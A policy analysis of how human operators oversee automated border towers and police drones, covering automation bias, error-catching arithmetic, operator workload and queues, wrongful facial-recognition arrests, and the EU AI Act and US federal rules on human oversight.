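The participants in the missile experiment can also be treated as checkers of the robot. Holbrook and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that participants gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones when the robot disagreed, and almost never changed an answer when it agreed. Across both cases, they would have caught about 34% of the robot's errors and overturned about 9% of its correct answers. At those rates, review helps only if the robot is wrong more than about 20% of the time. These estimates come from a deliberately difficult task, and an operator with a clear picture should do better. But an agency that assumes its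 operators catch 80% of errors needs evidence for that figure.

### When one error is worse than the other

A count of errors gives equal weight to a wrongful pursuit and a missed arrest. Multiplying each side of the condition by the harm its errors do accounts for the difference. Review then helps if *e* × *c* × (harm of an uncaught error) is greater than (1 − *e*) × *r* × (harm of a wrongly overturned output).

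The table shows the total harm per 1,000 outputs for the machine that is wrong 5% of the time and the checker who overturns 3% of its correct outputs. The less serious error counts as one unit of harm.

| How the errors compare | No review | Checker catches 80% | Checker catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally harmful | 50 | 38.5 | 63.5 |
| An uncaught error is ten times worse | 500 | 128.5 | 378.5 |
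| A wrongly overturned output is ten times worse | 50 | 295 | 320 |

The middle row could describe a machine that picks out people for a drone to follow. If the operator misses an error, the drone may follow an innocent person for an hour. If the operator wrongly rejects a correct pick, the agency loses one possible arrest. Anyone who thinks the first outcome is ten times worse than the second should want a human check, even if the operator catches only 30% of the errors.

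The last row applies to a machine that reports people who seem to have collapsed. A false report that the operator misses wastes a trip, but an operator who wrongly dismisses a correct report may leave someone to die. The check then does more harm than good, even if the operator catches 80% of the errors. An agency could let operators review these alerts and raise their priority, but require a closer view from a drone or an agent before anyone cancels one.

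The factor of ten is invented, and no experiment can determine the real one, because it depends on how much weight an agency gives to an innocent person's privacy, a smuggler's escape and a migrant's life. If CBP published its weights, people outside the agency could at least dispute them.

### Arrests after a false match

American police departments that use face recognition usually instruct officers to treat a match as a lead and confirm it before making an arrest. In several cases, officers confirmed a match that was wrong.

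Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a poor image from the shop's camera to his driving licence photo. Detectives had then put his picture in a line-up of six and shown it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the same video. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

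In February 2023 the same department arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a match and a photo line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and according to her lawsuit, nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. In New Jersey, Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in 2019, accused of shoplifting in a town about 30 miles from where he was at the time.

By January 2025, the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after false facial recognition matches. The count is a poor guide to how often human review fails, because police rarely publish how many searches they run or how many matches investigators reject. It also leaves out any wrongful arrests that never came to light.

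The cases are more useful for showing how a check can fail even when several people are involved. The software searches a large collection of photographs for the face most like the one in the image, so when it is wrong, it tends to return a lookalike. A witness who then sees that person's photo in a line-up is likely to make the same mistake. The line-up is therefore less independent than it seems, because the software chose the person for their resemblance to the face in the image.

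Even trained staff find it difficult to check face-recognition matches. In 2015 David White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to decide whether a target face was among eight candidates picked out by software. The officers made errors on about half of the adult faces and did no better than untrained students. Specialist examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate. Few studies have tested officials with the kind of machine they use at work, and this one suggests that experience alone doesn't make someone a good checker.

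Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. Its police may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They need other evidence linking the suspect to the crime, such as a phone record placing the suspect at the scene. A border agency that used drone footage to identify someone would need a similar rule, because an agent comparing the same footage with the same database photo adds little independent evidence.

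### Asking for the operator's judgment first

An operator who sees the label "person" before looking at the picture may see a person because the label suggests one. Green mentions hiding the label until the operator has recorded an answer as one remedy.

Experiments suggest that having checkers answer before they see the machine's suggestion helps but doesn't solve the problem. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that made people think before accepting a program's suggestion, including one in which they answered first. The designs reduced overreliance more than only explaining the suggestion did, though people liked them less. But participants in the missile experiment also answered first, and most still changed their answers when the robot disagreed.

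An operator's answer may not be independent either, even if it is given before the software's label appears. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased program kept making its errors after they stopped using it. An operator who has used a tower's software for months might have learned from it to call a huddled group of people "cattle", and might do so before seeing the label.

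Recording the operator's first answer is worthwhile even if it doesn't change the outcome. The records show how often operators change their minds and, once someone establishes what the object was, whether they were right to. The agency could then estimate *c* and *r* from ordinary work. Recording the answer takes a few seconds for each alert, so it makes most sense for labels that could lead to a confrontation.

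### Planting errors

Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A border agency could test its human checkers the same way, with false alerts and mislabelled pictures.

One reason to plant errors for human checkers to find is that people are bad at finding rare things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images like those of airport luggage missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An operator checking a machine that is nearly always right is also looking for something rare. Planted errors make mistakes more common, and in later laboratory work by the same group, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people stay alert to rare ones.

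Planted errors are also the most direct way to measure *c*. To measure *r*, the agency would have to include outputs it already knows are correct, since otherwise an operator could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The planted cases should look like real ones, or operators will learn to recognise them. The system must reveal that each one is a test before anybody sends officers to it. Good evidence that planted errors improve checking on towers or drones would require a trial.

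### Training that names the mistake

Skitka's second experiment tested three kinds of training on 144 students in the same simulator. Some were told they could check the program's instructions against the gauges, and others were told they had to. The rest were also told about automation bias and how to avoid it.

| Instruction | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
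| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, and here is how people go wrong | 2.59 |

Only the students who learned about the bias followed significantly fewer wrong instructions, and they still followed 43% of them. None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. Adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen message made no difference to either kind of error. A rule requiring operators to check every alert, or a reminder on the approval button, is therefore unlikely to achieve much by itself.

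The students did the task soon after the training, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Checkers would probably learn more from examples of a tower's past mistakes than from a general warning, especially if some showed people whom the software had labelled as animals.

### Adding a second reviewer

In the same experiment, pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. But the pairs shared a screen, only one of them could press the buttons, and the other had multiplication problems to do. A second reviewer who judges the same alert separately might still help.

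Whether a second reviewer reduces errors depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. Suppose each catches 30% of the machine's errors and wrongly overturns 3% of its correct outputs, and their mistakes are independent. If either reviewer can overturn an output alone, together they catch 51% of the errors but wrongly overturn 5.9% of the correct outputs. With a machine that is wrong 5% of the time, the total error rate rises to about 8.1%, compared with 6.35% with one reviewer. If both must agree to overturn an output, the rate is 4.6%, slightly better than the 5% with no review.

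The better rule for two reviewers again depends on the harm an error would cause. Either reviewer should be able to block a drone from following someone, because an uncaught error is worse than a lost arrest, but both should have to agree before a report of a collapsed person is cancelled.

If two reviewers look at the same blurred image under the same label, their mistakes won't be fully independent. The agency can reduce the overlap by hiding the label and the first reviewer's answer from the second reviewer, or by giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as a view from another camera. In the Williams case, that evidence could have been an account from a witness who had seen the thief in the shop.

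## How many robots one person can supervise

An operator can't catch errors in alerts that nobody has opened or drone video that nobody is watching. Agencies buy autonomous robots partly so that each operator can supervise more of them. An operator falls behind when supervising too many, but gets bored and loses practice when there is too little to do.

### The fan-out estimate

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it, including the time spent working out what it was doing. The estimate is

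fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can follow someone for nine minutes (its neglect time) before it needs a one-minute check. During those nine minutes the operator can check nine other drones, so one person can supervise ten in all (the fan-out). With teleoperation, neglect time is close to zero, so fan-out is close to one.

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) use neglect, the time a robot goes without the operator's attention, to estimate how much time an operator has for other robots, given the robot's autonomy and controls. The estimate is useful for comparing designs because it shows that halving the length of each check helps about as much as doubling the time between checks.

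Neglect time depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot can seem to be making good progress while heading into a dead end. Similarly, a drone that has switched to the wrong person may keep a steady picture. If the operator looks only every ten minutes, the drone will follow the wrong person for about five minutes on average before anyone could notice. An agency could double its calculated fan-out by checking half as often, but the drone would then follow an innocent person for twice as long on average.

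### When several robots need help at once

The estimate of ten also assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, note that it describes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from one robot to the next and no robot raises a false alarm. In practice, two drones may lose their targets in the same minute.

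Suppose the times between checks and the lengths of the checks vary randomly around the same averages of nine minutes and one minute. By a standard queueing formula, a request for help with ten drones then waits two minutes on average, and nearly four in five requests arrive when the operator is already busy. With five drones, the average wait is about half a minute.

More robots can also make each check slower. Olsen and Goodrich explain that the operator has to remember what every robot is doing, and working memory is limited. If switching between drones lengthened each check from 60 to 90 seconds, the estimate would fall from ten drones to seven, even before allowing for drones that need help at the same time.

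### Why a queue can outlast the deadline

Tower alerts create a similar problem. If an operator receives 15 alerts an hour and takes three minutes on average to review each one, reviews take up 45 minutes of every hour. Although that leaves 15 minutes free, an alert still waits nine minutes on average before anyone looks at it if alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely.

The spare 15 minutes can't prevent this, because they often come when there is nothing to review. A queue forms when three alerts arrive together or one review takes ten minutes. The table uses the same three-minute average and the usual mathematical model of random arrivals and review times.

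| Alerts an hour | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait | Alerts that wait more than five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1 minute | 7% |
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | 22% |
| 15 | 75% | 9 minutes | 49% |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 76% |

The wait depends on both the average review time and how much review times vary. If every review took exactly three minutes, the wait at 15 alerts an hour would be 4.5 minutes. Real alerts could also cluster more tightly than in the model, for example when a group of people splits up.

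The Border Patrol wants its docked drones in the air within five minutes of an alert. If each launch had to wait for a full review, approval alone would take more than five minutes for about two-thirds of alerts. The drone is much less likely to cause the delay, since docked drones in Sterling Heights, Michigan, can launch in as little as 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026).

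The agency could still keep a human in the loop by requiring only a quick check before launch. If an operator needed just 30 seconds to confirm that the picture showed a person, and had no other work, the same 15 alerts would wait about four seconds on average. The longer review could take place while the drone was on its way. But the quick check would have to interrupt other reviews, or it would wait behind them.

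In Dallas, people already approve each police drone launch. Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program* describes pilots who watch emergency calls as they come in and choose which ones need a drone. The city has eight docks, and its drones have responded to more than 2,000 incidents since May 2026. The pilots choose among calls that a person has already answered and described, whereas a border operator would start from a machine's alert.

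If two operators shared the 15 alerts, the average wait would fall from nine minutes to about half a minute. Each would be busy less than 40% of the time, and this spare time would let them answer quickly.

### One commander and more than a hundred vehicles

The best-known evidence for a much higher ratio comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied its final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at the Fort Campbell army base. A commander in a virtual reality headset sent drones and small ground vehicles to search buildings and find targets. On the main days of the study, the commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

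Adams and her co-authors estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Only 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates counted as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. The researchers conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots.

Adams told Oregon State University that the commanders chose "plays", much as a quarterback does in American football. A commander could order a search of a building, for instance, and the software would choose nearby vehicles and plan their routes. The commanders didn't drive the vehicles or watch a hundred videos. Other staff changed the batteries and watched for safety hazards.

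The study had only two commanders, and both had helped to develop the system. Because of rain, four of the twelve shifts with workload data took place in a hotel conference room with simulated vehicles. The eye tracker didn't fit under the headset, so the researchers couldn't measure visual workload and used an estimate from an earlier model. Visual workload is probably the most important part of the workload for someone who has to watch video of people.

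The task also left out the hardest part of enforcement, which is judging who someone is, such as whether a figure in a blurred picture is a smuggler or a rancher. Printed tags stood in for civilians, enemies and bombs, and a vehicle that read a tag looked up its meaning. The exercise is good evidence that one trained person can direct a hundred vehicles around a town, but it shows little about how many people one operator can fairly judge.

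In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested 34 online volunteers on a simple watching task. Each volunteer saw seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours and had to report the colour of the one that vanished. Adding or removing two to four drones between clips had no clear effect on accuracy, but adding eight lowered it. Even after small reductions, volunteers tended to report a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same.

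Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could report a missing drone by itself, so the clips measure attention rather than performance on a real job. They also cite earlier research suggesting that no single limit on swarm size fits every task. Still, their result suggests that an agency should be wary of sudden increases in the number of drones one person supervises. If one group of crossers set off several towers and each alert launched a drone, an operator comfortable with two drones might suddenly have to supervise eight.

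### One police pilot and four drones

American police forces have begun to let one pilot fly several drones. The police in Las Vegas received permission in September 2025, and DroneXL (2026) reports that 12 more public safety agencies had it by March 2026, including the New York and San Francisco police. Each pilot may operate up to four drones made by Skydio. One screen shows all the drones on a map with their live video, and the pilot can take manual control of any one with a click or order them all to land.

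The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve one person flying several drones at once. Part 107, its main rules for small drones, restricts the practice, so an agency working under it needs a waiver. In *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*, Zoldi reports that John Meehan of the FAA told a conference that the agency typically limits the ratio to about four drones per pilot, depending on the automation, the mission and what the pilot can handle. Applicants must show that extra aircraft won't make a mid-air collision or an injury on the ground more likely. Police forces can also get waivers under Part 91, the general rules for flying, and the approvals that DroneXL describes are based on those waivers.

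When the FAA considers a police force's request for a waiver to let one pilot fly four drones, it judges whether the pilot can fly them safely. It doesn't test whether the pilot would notice that one of them was following the wrong person, so the waiver isn't proof of good oversight.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would set broader rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final version was still under government review shortly before its deadline of 7 December 2026.

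The approvals only grant permission, and DroneXL gives no figures for how pilots perform with four drones instead of one. In the modest uses it describes, a pilot may send a fresh drone to replace one with a low battery, or send a second drone to a new call while the first flies home. In both cases the pilot mostly watches one scene while software handles the other aircraft, which is a different job from following four people at once.

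Staffing is the main reason for the change. EFF notes that FAA rules used to require a person to fly each police drone to the scene by hand. Skydio says in a sponsored Police1 article that agencies can now expand their programmes without hiring staff in proportion. DroneXL argues that Las Vegas, with 13 launch sites and more than 10,000 flights in 2025, couldn't keep a pilot for every dock. But 10,000 flights a year is little more than one an hour. If each lasted 20 minutes, fewer than one drone would be in the air on average, so a few pilots sharing all the docks could cover most hours with one drone each. They would need to supervise several drones each mainly at busy times, when they have the least attention to spare.

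According to Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*, the FAA has let Sunflower Labs, a private security firm, fly up to six drones per pilot. Each drone can fly for eight hours a day, so the company calculates that one pilot can support at least 18 of them. That works if the company can spread the flights evenly over the day. If each of the 18 drones was needed for eight hours at random times, more than six would be needed at once about 39% of the time. A drone responding to an intruder can't wait for a free pilot the way a scheduled patrol can.

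Even Skydio accepts that agencies need more than a waiver. Its *Multi-Drone Operations* advises them to set rules for when a pilot should not fly several drones, and to plan how the pilot will stay aware of all of them. A rule could, for example, require a pilot who takes manual control of one drone to hand the others to a colleague or send them home.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

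Giving operators fewer robots doesn't guarantee that they will pay attention. During the Second World War, British airmen searching for submarines by radar seemed to miss more of them as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem by having people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and press a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. He reported in 1948 that they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Performance held up much better when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

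Tower software takes over much of this kind of watching, which is a good reason to use it, but supervising drones can require it again. If a drone switches to the wrong person once in 200 flights, an operator who supervises 20 flights a shift will have one switch every ten shifts on average. These switches are rare and easy to miss, and the screen may not flag them.

This conflicts with the lesson from the queue, since operators need spare time to answer alerts quickly but may stop paying attention if they have too much of it. The best solution is to fill the gaps with useful work that they can interrupt immediately. For example, they could check a sample of what the software has discarded, which would also catch some of the people the towers miss. Mackworth's results also suggest moving operators to other duties about every half-hour, though a border agency would have to test whether that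 suits a more varied job.

### Taking over from a reliable machine

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge observed that operators lose skill at tasks that a machine usually does for them. She added that the machine is likely to fail in unusual conditions, which demand more skill than normal work.

Someone who takes over needs skill, but must also know what is happening at that moment. Bainbridge observed that factory operators would come in at least 15 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A drone pilot can take control with one click but may need much longer to work out where the drone is, whom it was following and what went wrong.

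In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that people in a driving simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. This gives a rough idea of the delay when a supervisor takes over a robot. The delay matters less for a drone than for a car because a drone can hover while the pilot catches up. The person it was following may walk out of view, but that is usually acceptable in enforcement.

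As the software improves, operators get less practice at taking over. Suppose a drone needs a person to take over once in 500 flights. An operator who supervises 20 flights a shift would take over about once every 25 shifts. If the drone became ten times more reliable, the operator would take over once every 250 shifts, or about once a year. The agency would have fewer failures, but the operator handling each one would be less practised. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

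Police drone programmes may be heading for this problem. Jason Damman, an airline pilot who trains drone pilots, warns in *How an aviation mindset can strengthen drone as first responder programs* that departments are adding capabilities faster than they build the training and procedures to support them. He bases this warning on professional judgment rather than accident figures. Airlines regularly send pilots back to simulators to practise failures, and an agency could similarly have operators fly by hand every week and deal with staged faults. It would have to count those hours when calculating how many staff the drones save.

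### Staffing the border's control rooms

The number of monitors in front of a border agent, sometimes nearly a dozen, is a poor measure of workload. Watching that many screens of empty desert until an alert arrives could be easier than supervising two drones that are following people.

Filling one seat around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. That is 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, or about five once the agency allows for leave, illness and training. The 88 camera and sensor specialists whom GAO counted on the northern border in 2024 could keep about 18 seats filled at any time, or just over two in each of the eight northern sectors if shared evenly. If all 115 posts had been staffed, they could have kept 23 seats filled.

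A single absence can therefore delay responses considerably. In the queue example, two operators answer an alert in about half a minute on average, while one operator takes nine minutes. Agents may cover for a missing operator, but then they aren't in the field.

CBP could estimate how many operators it needs from the number of alerts in a busy hour, the time each review takes and the longest wait it will accept. Harff reports in *New AI surveillance towers from General Dynamics deployed along US-Mexico border* that GDIT has deployed 203 towers, covering 566 miles of the northern and southern borders. Suppose each tower sent one alert every two hours and a review took three minutes. Five operators would fall further and further behind even if they did nothing but review alerts. Seven could hold the average wait to about half a minute if they shared one queue. Keeping seven on duty would take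 about 35 people on the payroll.

The alert rate is hypothetical, but staffing grows with the number of towers at any alert rate. At the rate assumed here, the 2,300 towers that CBP plans would keep nearly 60 operators busy at all times. Fewer false alarms or quicker reviews would reduce that number. An agency that cuts staff before its software improves will have longer queues in the meantime.

### What happened when Texas asked the public to watch

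Texas streamed video from border cameras to volunteers, which was a cheaper way to get more people watching. A coalition of border sheriffs ran the programme, called Virtual Border Watch, with a private company. People joined from around the world, including customers in an Australian pub.

In theory, a crowd could be very good at spotting crossers. If each volunteer had only a 10% chance of noticing a crosser, at least one of 20 volunteers watching the same camera independently would notice 88% of the time. But the crowd would also report more harmless events, and someone would have to review every report.

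The trial version produced 2,780 reports of suspicious activity. NPR reported in early 2009 that the full programme had led to four seizures totalling 1,500 pounds of marijuana and 30 incidents in which people turned back. In 2010 the Texas Tribune counted 26 arrests after about $4 million of spending, roughly $150,000 per arrest.

Arrests are an incomplete measure, as they were for the government's early border cameras, and these figures also don't show how many crossers the volunteers missed. The programme is therefore weak evidence about how well people detect crossers on video. It is better evidence that adding watchers achieves little unless the agency also adds people to check their reports and respond. A border agency that adds towers faces the same constraint.

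## What current law and agency rules require

The FAA's waivers limit how many drones one pilot may fly, but neither the European Union's AI Act nor the main US federal rules on government AI limit how many alerts one operator may handle. The AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but most of the relevant parts don't apply yet. The US relies mainly on policies that the executive branch wrote for itself and can waive.

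### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for others, which it classes as "high-risk". Some duties fall on the provider, usually the company that makes the system, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (*Article 14*, European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, wording as of 27 July 2026). The oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it safely and remain aware of automation bias.

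Article 14 requires that a person monitor the system and be able to intervene, but it leaves prior approval optional for nearly every step. A drone that starts following someone by itself could therefore meet these requirements if its operator could see what it was doing and call it off. A regulator might decide that the riskiest steps need prior approval, but the article doesn't list any.

The duty to provide a safe stop matters most when the radio link fails. If a drone kept following its target after losing the link, its maker would struggle to show that people can oversee it effectively.

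Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A European agency buying a tower should therefore receive the kind of accuracy figures that CBP has not published for its own towers. The article doesn't set a maximum miss rate, so a tower with a high miss rate could still be lawful if its maker reported its accuracy honestly and could argue that it was appropriate.

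### What the agency has to do

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Together, Articles 14 and 26 cover everything an operator needs to make a real decision except time. The "support" required by Article 26 could mean enough colleagues to share the alerts, but the article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An agency could therefore comply on paper while giving a well-trained operator more alerts than anyone could review.

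Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. The logs would preserve a record of which alerts preceded a death, even if the agency deleted the footage. Public authorities may use a high-risk system only if it is listed in an EU database, but entries for police and border systems go into a section that the public can't see. DHS, by contrast, publishes an inventory of its AI uses.

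### Which robots count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists most of the high-risk uses that matter here. Point 1(a) covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance by comparing features such as their faces with a database (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex III*). Point 1(a) applies no matter who uses the system.

Point 6 covers police systems that assess someone's risk of offending or becoming a victim, act as lie detectors, evaluate evidence or profile people. Point 7 covers border and migration systems, including lie detectors, risk assessments, help with asylum applications and, under point 7(d), systems for "detecting, recognising or identifying natural persons".

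Because the police list has no equivalent of point 7(d), the same tower can be high-risk when border guards use it but not when police do. The Commission's published examples support this reading. AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* lists towers and drones that flag human presence so that a patrol can respond as high-risk. AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement* excludes from the high-risk category a police robot or drone that looks for weapons and armed people at a reported crime scene, unless it also has biometric functions. It also excludes software that detects running, raised arms or a posture suggesting someone is holding a weapon.

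The Commission reasons that the police robot assesses a place rather than a particular person. I don't find this convincing, because the label "armed person" sends officers to a particular person.

A system that detects people in distress at sea also falls outside the border entry, and so isn't high-risk, if its alerts go only to search and rescue teams. That is sensible if the aim is to control enforcement, but the Act's accuracy and oversight duties may then not apply to the system, even though people could die if it fails to detect them. A tower that serves both rescuers and border patrols would still be high-risk.

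A maker can't avoid the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems just by promising that a person will check each alert. Article 6 exempts some systems that would otherwise count as high-risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. But the Commission refuses this exemption to a system that detects people hidden in vehicles, because its alerts lead officers to act. The same reasoning should apply to a surveillance tower.

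Makers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. Under the rule, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must document their assessment, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier object that no authority has to review the assessment before the system goes on sale.

These examples are guidance, and courts may disagree with them. The Act required classification guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) was still open for consultation in May.

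### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human approval only when a remote biometric system identifies someone. The deployer may not act on the identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Either person can therefore block a wrongful pursuit by refusing to confirm the match. But the article doesn't require them to look at different evidence, so the same lookalike could mislead both.

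The rule that two people must confirm a match doesn't apply to police, border and migration authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exemption isn't automatic, and an agency can't claim it just because a second check is inconvenient. But it is available to the authorities that can detain people. A security firm in a shopping centre could need two people to confirm a match, while border guards covered by the exemption could act after one person has checked it.

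Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three groups of exceptions: searches for missing people and certain victims, imminent threats to life and terrorist threats, and searches for suspects in listed serious crimes. Even in these cases, national law must permit the use, and a judge or independent authority must authorise it beforehand. In an emergency, police may start first but must request authorisation within 24 hours.

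The rules for searching recorded footage are less strict. Police must get authorisation in advance, or request it within 48 hours, to search for a particular suspect or convicted person. They don't need authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. They may not search faces without any link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and they may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a match.

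The table applies these rules to a tower and a drone.

| User in the EU | Tower that only labels people, animals and vehicles | Drone that matches faces to a database |
|---|---|---|
| Border guards | High-risk. People must be able to monitor and stop it, but needn't approve each alert | High-risk. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law exempts border guards |
| Police | Usually not high-risk, so Articles 14 and 26 don't apply | Live matching in public needs a listed purpose and outside authorisation. Two people must confirm a match, unless the law exempts police |
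| Private security firm | Usually not high-risk | High-risk where other law permits it at all. Two people must confirm a match |

A drone that follows someone without identifying them fits neither of the two columns. If border guards used it, it would be high-risk, because the Commission's examples include drones that detect people for a patrol and systems that track people at sea. Its operator would have to be able to stop the pursuit but wouldn't have to approve its start.

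### Who has to counter automation bias

Article 14 requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but the provider controls only some of its causes. A tower's maker can change the alert screen and the manual, but only the agency can change an operator's workload, shifts and training.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers share the duty even though Article 26 doesn't mention the bias. Deployers must appoint competent and trained overseers, and competence should include knowing about a bias that lawmakers considered important enough to name. This interpretation seems reasonable, but courts can't test it until the duties apply.

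Providers may try to comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act by adding a warning to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this approach because the article requires oversight to be effective. In Skitka's training experiment, a warning only partly reduced participants' errors, which supports their view.

A regulator would struggle to enforce the duty. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single mistaken approval doesn't prove that someone relied too much on the machine. Proof would usually require evidence from many decisions or an expensive experiment that recreated the job. Often nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been, especially when the question is whether an outcome was fair.

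Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators to rely on experts who review the working conditions and records. If time stamps showed that an operator had approved 40 alerts in two minutes, an expert could reasonably conclude that nobody had checked them. Tower alerts should be easier to assess than decisions about fairness, because a clear recording can often show whether an object was a cow or a person. A regulator could therefore enforce training, manageable workloads and adequate records, even though it can't enforce awareness directly.

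The Act mentions over-reliance on machines but not under-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that lawmakers would rather have people reject correct output too often than accept wrong output. That preference suits a drone that picks out suspects but would be dangerous for a system that reports collapsed people.

A decision that complies with the AI Act can still breach data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself count as such a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that giving a human formal power to decide may not be enough to avoid the restriction. A separate directive restricts police similarly. An officer who questions someone before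 detaining them adds new information, so the detention would be less likely to count as automated than a loan refusal based on a score alone.

### The delay to December 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities as the main reasons. The delay covers Articles 14 and 26, including the two-person check, but not the ban on most live face matching by police.

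If a system is already in use when the duties begin, they apply only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A border agency that installs a tower in November 2027 could therefore use it for about 33 months before Article 14 applied. A private firm's face-matching robot might never have to comply if it was in use before the duties began and its design didn't change significantly.

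The same regulation weakened a training duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. For operators who start work before December 2027, this general duty may be the only training requirement in the Act, though national law or their employer may require more.

### The national-security exclusion

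The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever uses them. Border surveillance could seem to qualify for this exemption because governments often describe irregular crossings as a security threat.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* includes the Act's explanation that the Act covers a military system if someone uses it for law enforcement or public security, even temporarily. A maker that sells the same system for both purposes must also comply. So the Act doesn't cover a tower that soldiers use only to watch for an invasion, but it does if border guards also use the alerts to catch people crossing irregularly.

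Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, warns that national and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. A government could exploit this by labelling a whole surveillance network as national security. The label would be hard to defend if the network's alerts mostly led to ordinary immigration stops, but outsiders could challenge it only if they knew how the government used the alerts.

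### US federal rules on high-impact AI

No US statute comparable to the AI Act covers border towers or police drones. The main federal rule is memorandum M-25-21, which OMB issued on 3 April 2025 to replace a 2024 memo. It applies to federal agencies, so city and state police don't have to follow it.

OMB's M-25-21 defines "high-impact" uses by their effect on rights or safety. For these uses, the agency must test the system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. It must also offer affected people a way to appeal where appropriate, and seek feedback from users and the public. Agencies had a year to comply, until 3 April 2026, and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't meet these requirements.

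The memo requires monitoring and general accountability but does not require a person to approve each action. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. A staff shortage in the Border Patrol's control rooms could tempt officials to waive requirements.

The memo presumes that biometric identification by law enforcement is high-impact, so a drone that identifies faces would be easy to classify. It makes the same presumption for robots and aircraft whose movements could seriously injure people. A tower that only tells people from animals is harder to classify because the memo doesn't list such systems. The agency has to decide whether the tower's alerts are a principal basis for what agents do next.

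DHS appears to have decided that some of these systems aren't high-impact, including the CBP system that Just Security criticised. If the towers aren't high-impact, CBP doesn't have to follow the memo's high-impact practices for them.

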